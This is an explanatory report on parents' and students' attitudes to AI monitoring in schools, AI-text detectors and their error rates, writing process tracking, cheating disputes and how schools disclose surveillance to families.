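Parents agree more about wanting to be consulted on AI in schools than about whether they favour it. In 2024, CDT asked half of the parents it surveyed how important it was for schools to seek their input before using AI or algorithms in decisions about their child's education, and 81% said it was extremely or very important. Of the other half, 89% wanted the school to notify them. In 2025, 72% of parents thought they should be able to opt their child out of classroom AI tools before teachers use them, compared with 43% of teachers.

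These questions are about AI in general, and none covers whether parents want a vote on monitoring software. CDT's questions about web filters are more relevant. At least three-quarters of parents thought it very or extremely important for schools to ask for their views on what to block, but only 15% said their school had done so, down from 27% the year before.

Yet 70% of parents in the PDK poll were satisfied with the amount of say they had in their child's education, ranging from 50% of Republicans to 80% of Democrats. A parent may trust the school with the timetable and still want to hear about a new program that reads her son's messages. It is also easy to tell a pollster that consultation is important, and these surveys can't show how many parents would attend a meeting.

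Some people would be content to let someone else make the rules. The Century Foundation asked voters whether teachers should handle technology on their own or the government should set clear guardrails, and 77% chose the government. The question offered no option for parents or school boards to decide.

### Which purposes parents accept

In 2024, CDT asked parents whether, given the choice, they would opt their child out if the child's school used AI or automated algorithms in place of human input. Parents in neither column were unsure.

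| Use | Would opt out | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on discipline | 57% | 30% |
| Deciding on enrolment | 54% | 32% |
| Confirming identity with biometric data | 53% | 35% |
| Assessing academic performance | 47% | 39% |
| Deciding on financial aid or scholarships | 45% | 42% |
| Detecting cheating or plagiarism | 43% | 43% |
| Student safety | 42% | 45% |

Purpose clearly matters, since the share of parents who would refuse an algorithm is 15 points higher for discipline than for safety. But parents are almost evenly divided even on safety, although 62% of the same parents were comfortable with activity monitoring. The wording probably explains much of this discrepancy, because CDT labelled the first answer "prefer human input". A parent who wants a counsellor to read alerts might choose that answer even if she is happy for software to generate them.

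The wording also makes it hard to tell whether parents object to the purpose of the monitoring or to the algorithm's role in it. Deciding on a punishment means judging a child, while detecting cheating or danger can leave the judgement to a person. Some parents may refuse the algorithm for discipline because they don't want a machine to decide punishments, but would accept monitoring that passes evidence to the principal. Cheating detection also evaluates students, yet hardly more parents would opt out of it than out of safety monitoring.

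Parents' concern also varies among the tools that schools present as safety measures. In the same survey, 34% of parents were concerned about wearable panic buttons and 64% about predicting which students would commit crimes or violence, which, unlike a panic button, involves labeling children as dangerous. 59% were concerned about schools sharing grades, attendance and discipline records with the police.

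No survey has asked parents about the same flag with two different outcomes, such as a suicide alert that leads to a counsellor and one that leads to a suspension. Comments from the 2019 survey suggest that the outcome would matter to parents. Supporters in every group mostly hoped to prevent violence and bullying, and one parent wrote of saving a child from "bullying, suicide or abuse". A parent who opposed monitoring feared that students would "get in trouble for every little thing" administrators disapproved of.

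### Black, Hispanic and white parents

Black and Hispanic parents are more concerned than white parents about many of the technologies in CDT's 2024 survey. These are the shares who were very or somewhat concerned:

| Subject | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security of student data | 54% | 69% | 67% |
| Software that adapts lessons to the student | 29% | 51% | 45% |
| Cameras with face recognition | 43% | 50% | 56% |
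| Sharing student data with police | 54% | 63% | 66% |
| Predicting crime or violence | 60% | 67% | 73% |
| AI proctoring of exams at home | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| Tracking students' location | 63% | 62% | 65% |

CDT surveyed only 126 Black parents, so their figures could easily be off by eight or nine points by chance. The seven-point gap between Black and white parents on predicting crime may therefore not be real, but the gaps on data privacy and adaptive software are too large to attribute to chance.

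Burke and colleagues suggest that some of the concern arises because American schools punish students of colour more often, which gives their parents more reason to expect that a flag will lead to punishment. That fits concerns about police and predictions of violence, but it doesn't easily explain the largest gap, which is over software that chooses the next maths exercise. Some parents may distrust any system that sorts children, or trust schools less in general.

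In the 2019 survey, people from racial and ethnic minorities saw more risk in social media monitoring than white people did, averaging 14.59 compared with 13.73 on a scale from 3 to 21. But their average support was almost the same, at 4.40 compared with 4.53. These averages combine all four groups of participants, not just parents. CDT's 2024 results don't compare parents' comfort with activity monitoring by race, so it's unclear whether Black and Hispanic parents are less willing to accept it.

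In Massachusetts, parents' views of AI in schools differed less by race than by gender, age, income or education. The pollsters surveyed extra Black, Latino and Asian parents there to get better estimates.

### What panels and sponsors do to the figures

Several polls in 2026 asked American parents about AI in the classroom, and their results are hard to reconcile. EdChoice's *The Public, Parents, and K–12 Education* (2026) reports that 60% of school parents support it. But Terry's *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (2026) describes a poll in which 56% wanted schools to block students' use of AI completely. The Institute for Family Studies published a piece headlined *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1*, while the National Parents Union, an advocacy group, says on its website that parents don't want bans.

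Each pollster may have counted the answers correctly, because a parent who likes the idea of AI in class could also support a pause, which sounds temporary and cautious. In the Institute for Family Studies poll, 75% supported a pause and 25% opposed it, so no parents were recorded as unsure. The institute published the poll about a week after New York City's schools announced their own pause.

*Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (National Parents Union, 2026) cites as its main evidence against bans that only 1% of parents want no screen time for learning. This figure doesn't measure support for AI, because a parent can want two hours of screens a day and no AI.

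Sponsors also choose the headlines. Only 49% of the voters in the Century Foundation's report thought schools should keep classroom technology and AI to a minimum, though its title, *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools* (Morgan, 2026), suggests near-universal opposition. CDT criticises student monitoring, and many of its questions dwell on risks, as one might expect. Its critical stance also makes its finding that most parents are comfortable with monitoring more convincing than the same finding would be from a company that sells the software.

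Another problem is that many surveys about AI in schools do not choose participants at random. aiEDU's *K-12 AI Research Atlas* (2026) catalogues 360 studies of attitudes to AI in schools and how schools use it. Of these, 81 are surveys that sampled at random and 186 are surveys that did not, usually because participants had signed up to an online panel. Only 67 of the studies covered parents, while 148 covered students.

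Opt-in panels can involve a lot of selection. The 2019 survey was available to roughly 15,000 panel members, of whom about 1,600 opened the information page, 690 agreed to take part, and 529 remained after the researchers and the panel company removed poor responses. CDT fills quotas so that its samples match the country on basic characteristics, but quotas can't correct for a willingness to answer questions online. Parents who share their opinions with a panel company may be more relaxed about data collection than other parents, in which case the polls would overstate comfort with monitoring.

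The gap of almost 40 percentage points between teachers' and parents' awareness is far too large to be explained by the choice of survey panel. The rise in parents' awareness from 45% to 50% could be random variation.

### Parents who want to watch

Most parents also want to be able to monitor their children's chatbot use themselves. Between 28 May and 1 June 2026, National Parents Union (2026) asked 1,527 parents of public school students what the law should require AI chatbots to do for minors. Of these parents, 83% supported giving parents "the ability to see conversations their child has had", and 8% opposed it. 90% wanted chatbots to alert parents when a child discusses potentially harmful or illegal behaviour.

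The question covered all chatbots, whether or not a school provides them. It listed five protections and no drawbacks, and each protection got at least 81% support. Support might fall if the question also mentioned that a girl who knows her father can read her chats may stop asking chatbots about her health. Even so, only 8% of parents rejected the idea outright.

Students' conversations with AI can be more private than anything in a school essay. In CDT's 2025 survey, 42% of students said they or a friend had used AI for mental health support during the past school year. A parent who wants to read such a conversation can't object to monitoring itself. A parents' group found that 86% of parents wanted to ban technology companies from harvesting children's data, which suggests that many parents object to who receives the information.

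Children may see it the other way round, like the German pupils who would share their learning data with a teacher but not with their parents.

### When a parent agrees and the child objects

Parents make many decisions that their children dislike, including about vaccinations and operations, and there is a good case for treating safety monitoring the same way. A 14-year-old who is planning to kill herself may want to be left alone, and if she could switch off the software, it would miss one of the students it is meant to find. Younger children also can't be expected to weigh a small risk of disaster against a loss of privacy.

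The comparison with medicine has two weaknesses, however. There is good evidence that vaccines work, but not that monitoring reduces suicide. A doctor also has to explain an operation before a parent consents to it, whereas half of parents don't know that their child's school monitors students, so they haven't meaningfully consented.

The child's objection can also make monitoring less useful. Burke and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which six in ten students were uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts online if they knew they were being monitored. If a student who objects writes to friends on another device instead, the parents' consent achieves very little.

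Children sometimes need privacy from their own parents. In 2024, 35% of LGBTQ+ students were comfortable with monitoring, compared with 55% of other students. At schools with monitoring, 12% of students said it had revealed their own or another student's sexual orientation or gender identity without permission. If a student fears how a parent will react, that parent's consent to monitoring can't settle whether the school should tell the parent what it finds.

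One family's consent doesn't cover everyone whose writing the software scans. In the Lawrence case, the flagged words were in a friend's college essay, and that friend's parents might have viewed monitoring differently.

Researchers who study children already ask them to agree to take part. In the English study, students up to the age of 15 could take part only if they signed an assent form and a parent signed a consent form, while those aged 16 and over consented for themselves. A school could follow the same rule for an optional tool, such as a webcam that measures attention, and stop using it for any student who refuses. The rule works less well for suicide alerts, because a student who refuses may be in danger. A school could reasonably overrule that refusal, but it would then have a stronger duty to tell the student what the software reads and to keep the results out of her discipline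 record. One student in the English study asked for a similar assurance that the system would be used "only and just for the purpose of saving lives".

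## Monitoring of student writing and the fear of being accused of cheating

Parents can fear that their child will let a chatbot write her essays, or that a teacher will accuse her of cheating when she wrote them herself. Software that checks students' writing may ease the first fear because it makes cheating riskier, but it can worsen the second because it also flags some honest students.

Surveys of parents have mostly measured worry about cheating rather than about false accusations. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI but Worry About Impacts* (2026) draws on a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 720 American parents and caregivers of 12- to 18-year-olds. More than a quarter ranked academic honesty as their top concern about AI in their child's education, making it the most common top concern, ahead of data privacy and harm to learning. The list of concerns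 didn't include false accusations. In CDT's 2024 survey, parents split evenly over cheating detection. Both fears could have contributed to that split, but the survey didn't ask parents for their reasons.

More than 40% of American teachers in grades 6 to 12 used an AI-text detector in a recent school year, according to a CDT poll cited in NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). A teacher in Maryland sent 17-year-old Ailsa Ostovitz a screenshot from a detector showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on an assignment, part of which described the music she listens to. Ostovitz denied using AI and asked the teacher to try another detector, but the teacher didn't reply and lowered her grade. Her mother, Stephanie Rizk, met the teacher about two months later. According to Rizk, the teacher had never seen Ostovitz's message, and after the meeting no longer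 believed that she had used AI. Rizk still thought a detector might be useful once a teacher knew how well a student could write.

### How AI-text detectors work

Detectors work only from the finished text, and many exploit the fact that a language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts detectors into three families. Detectors in the simplest family use a language model to measure how predictable each word is. If a student writes that "technology plays an important role in today's society", the model could have predicted most of the words, so the sentence looks like AI writing. The second family uses more elaborate measures, such as comparing the probabilities that different language models give to the same text. The third consists of classifiers, which developers train on large collections of human and AI writing to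 tell the two apart.

A plagiarism checker can show the teacher the passage that a student copied. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that an AI-text detector provides no such evidence, only a verdict and a score. A student accused of using AI can say little to dispute the score, because there is no source passage to compare with her own, as there would be if she were accused of copying.

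The score is also easy to misread. Turnitin, a longtime seller of plagiarism checkers to schools, reports the share of the text it judges to be AI-generated. GPTZero, a competitor, reports how likely it is that AI was used at all. A Turnitin score of 76% doesn't mean a 76% chance that the student cheated. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, told NPR that a score below 50% means the text is more likely to be human-written. If the program in Ostovitz's case works the same way, its score was evidence in her favour.

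Many students also use AI for part of the work. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) notes that a single score doesn't distinguish text written with some AI help from text written entirely by AI. Zi Shi, a high school student in Ohio whose first language is Mandarin, told NPR that GPTZero had flagged an English assignment he wrote himself. His teacher suggested that the cause might have been Grammarly, a program that corrects grammar and can also generate text. Shi said he had only used it to clean up his writing. The detector doesn't take into account whether the school's rules allowed that.

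### How often detectors are wrong

Some detectors almost never flag human writing, while others flag nearly all of it. Park and colleagues tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. An editing company, where one of the researchers works, supplied 135,389 manuscripts in two versions, the original and one corrected by a native speaker. The table shows how often six of the detectors flagged manuscripts from 2018 to 2022. Hardly any of these writers could have used ChatGPT, so the researchers counted every flag as a false positive.

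| Detector | Family | Author's version flagged | Corrected version flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Word predictability | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | Classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Language-model comparison | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | Classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | Language-model comparison | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | Language-model comparison | 0.0% | 0.1% |

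The first two detectors are useless for this kind of writing, at least on their standard settings. Binoculars did extremely well on false positives, but a program that never flagged anything would have none, so a school also needs to know how much AI-written text Binoculars catches.

Schools usually buy commercial detectors, and none of the 13 is commercial. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports more encouraging results for two commercial products, GPTZero and Pangram. The researchers ran both on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT's release, and both labeled very few of them "AI". But both products can also label a text "mixed", and false positives became more common when the researchers counted that label as AI use. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when they also accepted less confident verdicts. The risk to an honest student therefore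 depends on which product her school buys and which labels the school acts on.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports higher figures for the same two products. With a cut-off of 50%, Pangram flagged 14.9% of scholarly abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of those authors probably did use AI, so these aren't false positive rates. Both products flagged abstracts outside science and engineering far more often than those within it, which could reflect a weakness in the detectors or a real difference in who uses AI.

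Mike Perkins of British University Vietnam, who has tested Turnitin, GPTZero and Copyleaks, is more critical. He told NPR that such tools are "not fit for purpose". He found that they flagged human writing and missed AI writing, and that they were even less accurate when someone had altered the AI text to seem more human. Carrie Cofer, an English teacher in Cleveland, tried GPTZero on a chapter of her doctoral dissertation, and it labelled the chapter as about 90% AI-written.

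The evidence on second-language writers is mixed. Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that several popular detectors were biased against these writers. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Turnitin then reported a significant difference only in texts under 300 words, which are shorter than the company recommends. Such a bias could arise because people with a smaller vocabulary use more common words, which are predictable. Shi thought that repeating words made his writing look like AI.

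The corrected manuscripts partly test that explanation. If detectors mistook a learner's English for AI, corrections by a native speaker should reduce false positives. This happened with MAGE, but Fast-DetectGPT flagged the corrected versions more often, so the 13 detectors clearly don't share one bias. Park and colleagues had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers, so their results can't show which group is flagged more. The texts were also academic papers rather than school essays. The risk for a child learning English probably depends on the product. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* also mentions anecdotes of both people and detectors mistaking autistic writers' style for AI.

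### From error rates to accusations

As with alerts for rare dangers, a detector with a low false positive rate can still produce many wrong accusations if few students cheat. Suppose a school collects 1,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-written. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 90 guilty students and 18 honest ones, so one flag in six is wrong. These numbers are invented, and so are the others in this table:

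| AI-written essays, of 1,000 | False positive rate | Guilty students flagged | Honest students flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 20 | 2% | 18 | about 20 | 52% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 18 | about 2 | 10% |

When only 20 essays are AI-written, a teacher who believes every flag will be wrong more often than right, even though the detector is as good as before. An honest student's risk of being flagged is 2% per essay in both of the first two rows, but a flagged essay is now less likely to be AI-written.

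The risk also adds up. A student who hands in 20 essays a year, each with an independent 2% chance of a false positive, has about a one-in-three chance of being falsely flagged at least once. The chances probably aren't independent, because a student whose style resembles AI will keep writing that way. Fewer students would then be falsely flagged, but some of them would be flagged several times, and a teacher might treat the third flag as confirmation of the first two even though the same writing style caused all three.

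A flag does less damage if the teacher treats it as a reason to look further. John Grady, who teaches at Shi's high school, told NPR that he runs every essay through GPTZero and investigates those that score above 50%. He checks the revision history to see how long the student worked and how much they edited, then talks to students who seem to have done very little. He estimates that about 75% of them admit to using AI, and those who do have to rewrite the essay for less credit. The 75% figure doesn't measure the detector's accuracy, because he only talks to students whose revision history also looks suspicious, and some who deny using AI may be lying.

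Rules about detectors don't guarantee that teachers will be this careful. Turnitin warns schools not to use its score as the only basis for action against a student. Ostovitz's district doesn't pay for a detector and advises its teachers not to rely on one, but her teacher used one anyway.

### What a writing record shows

Process tracking lets the teacher see how a student wrote a text as well as the finished result. The revision history in Google Docs is a basic version, and the browser extension Draftback can replay it as a video.

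Newer products record more. In *Writing process tracking is coming to Grammarly*, Mills describes an early version of Grammarly's Authorship tool. Its report showed the time spent on the document and a sped-up replay of the writing, and the tool tried to label each piece of text as human-authored, AI-generated, "sourced" or "unverified". Grammarly says the tool tracks writing activity across browser tabs, which would help it distinguish typed text from text copied from a chatbot. As Mills understood it, the labels didn't come from statistical detection.

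Turnitin's Clarity is a workspace where students write the whole assignment. According to THE Journal's *New Turnitin Product Offers AI-Powered Writing Tools with Instructor Guardrails* (2025), instructors can see pasted text, typing patterns, writing time and earlier drafts. Turnitin also advertises a playback with "flagged points of interest", so the software influences which moments a teacher looks at.

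A record like this is better evidence than a detector's score because the student and the teacher can both examine it. An hour of false starts and rearranged paragraphs would be hard to explain if a chatbot had written the essay. But Watkins, in *When Algorithms Watch You Write*, points out that a student can get round the tracking by opening a chatbot in another tab and typing out its answer. An honest student can also leave a suspicious record, for example by drafting in a different program and pasting in the result.

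Teachers have to interpret the records that process tracking produces, even if Watkins is right that the software, unlike a detector, won't mislabel human writing as AI. In *Educators' and Students' Perceptions of the Use of Writing Surveillance Tools*, Ujvari and Odeh (2026) gave 22 English lecturers at two Palestinian universities descriptions of seven writing histories, based on real students' essays. The lecturers rated the likelihood of AI use as 1 (no evidence), 2 (unlikely), 3 (moderately likely) or 4 (highly likely).

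| What the writing history shows | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Whole text appears at once, then someone swaps correct words for misspelled ones | 3.7 |
| Whole text appears at once | 3.5 |
| Large sections pasted in, with few changes | 3.5 |
| A few sentences typed and deleted, then a longer passage pasted in | 3.2 |
| Style changes suddenly halfway through | 3.1 |
| Gradual typing with pauses and corrections | 2.0 |

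Some lecturers thought AI use was moderately likely even for the student who typed gradually. Lecturers also disagreed about a seventh student, who left a draft alone for days and then typed a large amount just before the deadline. Some suspected AI, while others thought the student had just procrastinated. One lecturer cautioned that pasting in large sections doesn't prove that AI wrote them. The ratings show which patterns lecturers find suspicious, but not how often each pattern comes from AI use.

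### Proof of innocence or being watched while thinking

Researchers have hardly studied what parents think of process tracking, and they don't seem to have run any surveys or experiments on it. The evidence on students comes mostly from universities.

Ujvari and Odeh also surveyed 107 students of English, all but nine of them women. The students and their lecturers rated two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The first was that tracking would be useful for assessing students' development as writers, which students rated 4.0 on average and lecturers 4.4. The second was that tracking would be acceptable for other purposes, such as punishment or surveillance against cheating. Students rated this 2.8, slightly below the midpoint, and lecturers rated it 3.8.

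The difference between the students' two ratings suggests that purpose matters to them, but one statement was also about whether tracking is useful and the other about whether it is acceptable, and people can object to a tool they find useful. When Ujvari and Odeh asked students whether they would feel uncomfortable if teachers tracked their writing, the average response was neutral (3.0). The students wanted teachers to explain how they would use the data (3.9).

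Some students see a writing record as protection. *Gain Insight Into Student Writing in the AI Era* (Caloiaro and Lilienthal, 2025) describes a trial of Grammarly's Authorship tool in engineering and medical writing courses at the University of Florida. Use was voluntary and earned no marks, and about 40% of students tried it in at least one activity. One said it helped with "proving the use of my text" because their natural style resembled a chatbot's. Another thought its value depended on whether it encouraged learning "rather than just surveillance". The rest may have objected to the tool or just not bothered with it. Lilienthal works for Grammarly, so the favourable quotations are weaker evidence than the reservation.

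Watkins, who teaches writing, explains why a record of the writing process can feel intrusive even to someone with nothing to hide. While writing the essay about tracking, Watkins wrote and deleted rants, moved sentences into other notes and kept starting again, and would be "mortified" if anyone saw the whole process. Watkins also imagines a student who sticks to simple words so that nobody sees them struggle to spell harder ones. A commentator on the website of the International Center for Academic Integrity compares Authorship's replay to exam proctoring and says it turns an essay into a kind of closed examination.

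These are arguments by teachers, and little research has tested them. *Phenomenology of writing with unfamiliar tools in a semi-public environment* reports on interviews with graduate students who wrote in a classroom on computers that tracked their keystrokes and eye movements. Some benefited from seeing and discussing the results, but all struggled with the setting, and their difficulties included anxiety about surveillance. The computers were unfamiliar and other people were in the room, so it is impossible to tell how much of the discomfort came from the keystroke tracking.

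It is also unclear whether tracking changes how students write. The Palestinian students only predicted that it would make them more aware of their writing process (3.9) and more accurate (3.8).

Ostovitz is a clearer example of a student changing her writing because of a detector. She now runs all her homework through several detectors and rewrites any of her own sentences that they flag as possibly AI-written, which adds about half an hour to each assignment. She does this so that her honest work won't be mistaken for cheating, and nothing suggests that the changes improve it.

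In the Reddit posts collected in *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education*, students often feared being accused of cheating before anyone had accused them. Students discussed detectors more often than teachers did (31.9% compared with 20.4%), and students' posts about detectors were especially negative. One student wrote that a teacher had asked ChatGPT whether it wrote the student's essay, and it replied that it had. Such an answer is worthless as evidence, but the student said they had to explain this to several teachers and school board members. Upset people are more likely to post, so Reddit can't show how common these fears are.

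### Letting students control the record

According to Watkins, Grammarly first marketed Authorship to students who feared being accused of cheating and had little defence, whereas Turnitin offered Clarity to teaching staff. The products record similar things, but Authorship lets students produce evidence when they need it, while Clarity gives teachers access from the start.

In *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta*, Mills describes a compromise in which students create their own Authorship report and send a link to it, but leave out the replay of their writing. The teacher can still see where the text came from. Mills thinks the full replay is unnecessary and might make some students self-conscious about rough drafts.

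*IRIS* (2026) presents a tool that helps writers explore the history of their own documents, and notes that most earlier tools were designed for studying someone else's writing. *Student Perspectives on Writing Surveillance* (Horvath, 2025) describes nearly the opposite arrangement in a trial at Tufts University. Students wrote on a platform with AI tools that their teachers had approved, and the platform summarised their behaviour and flagged it for teachers to review.

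Student control also has critics. Potkalitsky argues in *Process Tracking Is Not the Answer* that even voluntary reports may make the technology behind surveillance seem normal. Voluntary sharing can also become compulsory in practice. If most students hand in a report, a teacher may start to suspect a student who doesn't, even if that student only wants to keep her drafts private. Caloiaro and Lilienthal planned to follow the voluntary trial in Florida with a test of required use.

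Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Instructors Guide to Grammarly Authorship* presents the tool both as a way to reduce cheating and as a way to understand how students use AI creatively. A student who sees only that Authorship is on can't know which purpose her teacher has in mind.

There seems to be no experiment that keeps the writing record the same and changes only its stated purpose or who controls it. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of monitoring, discussed under "Does describing a tool as a learning aid reduce fear?"

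### When families dispute an accusation

Schools can handle suspected cheating without a formal accusation. Education Week (2025) describes a school where teachers can see whether a student did a lot of cutting and pasting. Teachers who suspect AI use talk to the student about appropriate uses and may let the student redo the assignment.

Some disputes end up in court. These cases are too unusual to show how often schools accuse students wrongly, but they suggest what evidence can settle a dispute. In 2024 a federal judge refused a request by parents in Hingham, Massachusetts, to raise their son's grade after teachers accused him of using AI on a class project. According to The 74's *Judge rebuffs family’s bid to change grade in AI cheating case* (2024), the judge saw no sign that the teachers had been "hasty". Turnitin had flagged the work, but the school also had better evidence, which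 anyone could check without trusting a detector. The Decoder's *US court ruling backs schools' right to penalize students for AI cheating* reports that the assignment cited books that don't exist, including references to an author called Jane Doe.

University students have won some disputes over accusations of cheating with AI. At Adelphi University in New York, Turnitin gave a student's essay an AI score of 100%. The university found him guilty of misconduct and rejected his appeal, but he sued and won, according to Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*. Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F for supposedly AI-generated work.

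The Almanac describes a lawsuit by Takashi Kato, whose son was in his second year of high school in Palo Alto, California. According to the suit, the boy's teacher said Turnitin had flagged 76% of his essay on *The Crucible* and that he had admitted using Grammarly to look for synonyms, which Kato denied. The boy had to rewrite the essay in class and got a D. The family submitted nearly 1,200 pages of evidence, including drafts and notes, and gave the school access to the document's revision history, but the school refused to raise his grade.

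The suit describes the teacher's retake policy as non-punitive, but Kato considered the retake a punishment because it lowered his son's grade. A supervised essay shows what a student can write without AI, but an honest student may do worse in class than at home, with less time and more pressure. Cartwright reports in *Family drops lawsuit that disputed PAUSD’s claims their son cheated* that the family dropped the case on 2 September 2026 and that the boy moved to another school. No court ruled on whether he had used AI.

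## What schools can explain, and what they tell parents now

A school can tell parents that it uses AI monitoring (notice), what the monitoring is for (a purpose explanation), how the tool works, how often it makes mistakes, and what parents may refuse. A school that promises "transparency" may mean only one or two of these, and may leave out what parents most need to know.

### Five kinds of disclosure

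Suppose a district of 5,000 students uses software that scans their school accounts for signs of suicide or violence. The table gives a sentence the district might write for each kind of disclosure. The figures are invented.

| What the school discloses | What it might write | What a parent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That monitoring happens | "Software scans what your child writes and searches for in their school account, including at home." | Tell her son, and suggest that he keep his diary somewhere else |
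| What it is for | "We use it to find students in danger, and never for discipline." | Complain if an alert leads to a detention |
| How it works | "A program flags worrying text, a reviewer at the company reads it, and a school counsellor gets the alert." | Ask what the reviewer can see, and who answers alerts at night |
| How often it errs | "Last year we received 300 alerts, and 190 were false alarms." | Ask what her son actually wrote before assuming the worst |
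| What parents may refuse | "You can switch off monitoring outside school hours, but not during the school day." | Switch it off in the evenings if she wants to |

A parent can't ask about the errors of a program she has never heard of, so the other disclosures largely depend on notice. But notice can go out of date. Bellwether's *Agency in the Algorithm*, a 2026 report based on interviews with researchers, parent advocates and district leaders, describes AI as a layer inside many digital products that families already use. A school could announce a program in September, and an update could add new AI features in January.

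An explanation of why a school monitors students is partly a promise about how people will behave, so parents can't check it when they read it. Its reliability also depends on who makes it. Gaggle can tell parents that its product isn't meant for punishment, but the school decides what happens to a student after an alert.

Schools can explain how a tool works only if they know. Vendors keep some details secret, and publishing a full list of flagged words would help students avoid them. Most parents could do without the list and would find it more useful to know whether a person reads an alert before anyone calls the police. Schools also differ in how well they understand AI. Bellwether cites a RAND survey in which 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers in generative AI by autumn 2024, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts. Families in poorer districts may therefore get worse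 explanations, even from schools that want to be open.

Error rates are easy to present misleadingly. In the invented district, 63% of alerts were false alarms. If the software scanned 8 million documents, the district could also truthfully write that fewer than one document in 40,000 caused a false alarm, which sounds far better. A parent who has just had a call from the school about an alert needs the 63%. If she wants to know how likely the software is to flag her son by mistake in a year, the answer is at most about 4%, based on 190 false alarms among 5,000 students.

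A district can work out what share of its alerts are false alarms by recording what staff conclude about each one. Lawrence's schools had such records, but the public learned what they contained only because journalists requested them. Finding out how many students in danger the software missed is much harder, so a district that reports its errors honestly would have to say that this number is unknown.

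### Being told and being asked

Being transparent with parents about monitoring is different from getting their consent. A school can fully disclose hallway cameras that no parent can refuse. It can also get a signed consent form from a father who didn't read it and so learned nothing from it.

Under opt-in, a school monitors only the children whose parents say yes, while under opt-out it monitors every child unless a parent says no. The difference matters most for families who don't answer. In a class of 30 where five parents say yes, three say no and 22 never reply, the school would monitor five children under opt-in and 27 under opt-out, even though the parents' opinions are the same in both cases.

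For suicide alerts, opt-in would leave most of this class unmonitored, largely because parents don't answer emails, and that is a real loss if the alerts work. For a webcam that measures attention, opt-in seems the better default, because a child loses little if her parents forget to reply. Opt-out is fair only if the notice reaches parents, and about half of American parents don't know that their child's school monitors students.

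Either kind of choice can also leave parents with little real freedom to refuse. If refusing means their child loses the school laptop, many will agree to monitoring they dislike.

Some student privacy advocates oppose asking parents about every tool. *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts*, from the privacy group PIPC, cites a warning by the School Superintendents Association that compulsory opt-in or opt-out would burden schools and might lead teachers to give up on educational technology. PIPC adds that parents would have to evaluate complicated risks themselves. The argument is strong when a child uses dozens of learning apps, but weaker for a single program that reads a student's messages. A school could also assess the risks itself and still let parents refuse.

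### What parents ask for

Most parents want schools to tell them about AI use. In the National Parents Union poll of May 2026, 88% of 1,527 public school parents said schools should inform parents if their child will use or interact with AI, and 7% said they should not. 87% wanted to know if the school will share their child's information or assignments with AI, and 84% wanted it to disclose whether and how staff use AI.

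None of these questions mentions monitoring. The one about information and assignments comes closest, because a teacher who runs an essay through an AI-text detector is sharing that essay with AI. But parents may have been thinking of chatbots when they answered.

Most parents want influence as well as information. In a February 2026 National Parents Union poll of 1,511 parents, about two-thirds said more needs to be done to tell parents what data educational technology platforms collect (66%) and how the data may be used (67%), and to give parents a say (67%). Asked about decisions on AI tools at their child's school, 40% wanted to be involved and felt they had enough information, 39% wanted to be involved but needed more information, and 16% preferred to leave the decisions to the school.

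The polls don't show that telling parents about monitoring would reassure them. People often want information because they expect it to matter, and it may be bad news. A parent might want to know about monitoring so that she can object to it or warn her child. She might also think that schools owe parents this information, however it makes her feel.

Telling parents about the software could worry those who had never heard of it. The parents in the poll also didn't know what the school would tell them, so many of the 88% might feel better on learning that a program only suggests maths exercises, or worse on learning that it scans private messages. To find out whether an explanation reassures people, researchers have to give it to some and not others, then compare how they feel. Such experiments are discussed under "Does describing a tool as a learning aid reduce fear?"

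### What parents receive

Schools could use their handbooks to tell families about monitoring, but many don't. For *A policy void*, Mercer (2025) searched 325 handbooks from public schools in one southeastern US state, 278 for students and 47 for staff. None mentioned face recognition or any other biometric data (data from physical features, such as fingerprints). Only 24, all for students, disclosed that the school had cameras.

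Mercer quotes one of the 24, which tells families that there are cameras on campuses and buses and that "Occasionally, video segments are used in student disciplinary investigations". This is better than nothing, since parents learn that the cameras exist and that footage may be used to judge students' conduct. But they can't tell from it whether a person watches the video or software analyses it. According to Mercer, major manufacturers sell schools cameras with face recognition that they can choose to switch on, so two schools with the same sentence in their handbooks could be using their cameras very differently.

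The study can't show that schools concealed face recognition, because Mercer didn't check which schools used it, and those without it had nothing to disclose. Schools may also have told parents in enrolment papers or technology agreements, which the study didn't cover. Over 90% of the student handbooks didn't mention cameras at all. Since school cameras are so common, this is stronger evidence that handbooks leave out surveillance that schools use.

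*AI Is Moving Fast—But School Responses and Parent Opinions Are Not* (2025), from the education research centre CRPE, reports on a national survey from spring 2025 that used a randomly recruited panel. Among families with a child in elementary school, 96% said the school hadn't communicated an AI policy or didn't know whether it had. Among those with a child in secondary school, the figure was 83%. Because the report combines the two answers, its figures don't show whether schools sent nothing or parents missed the email.

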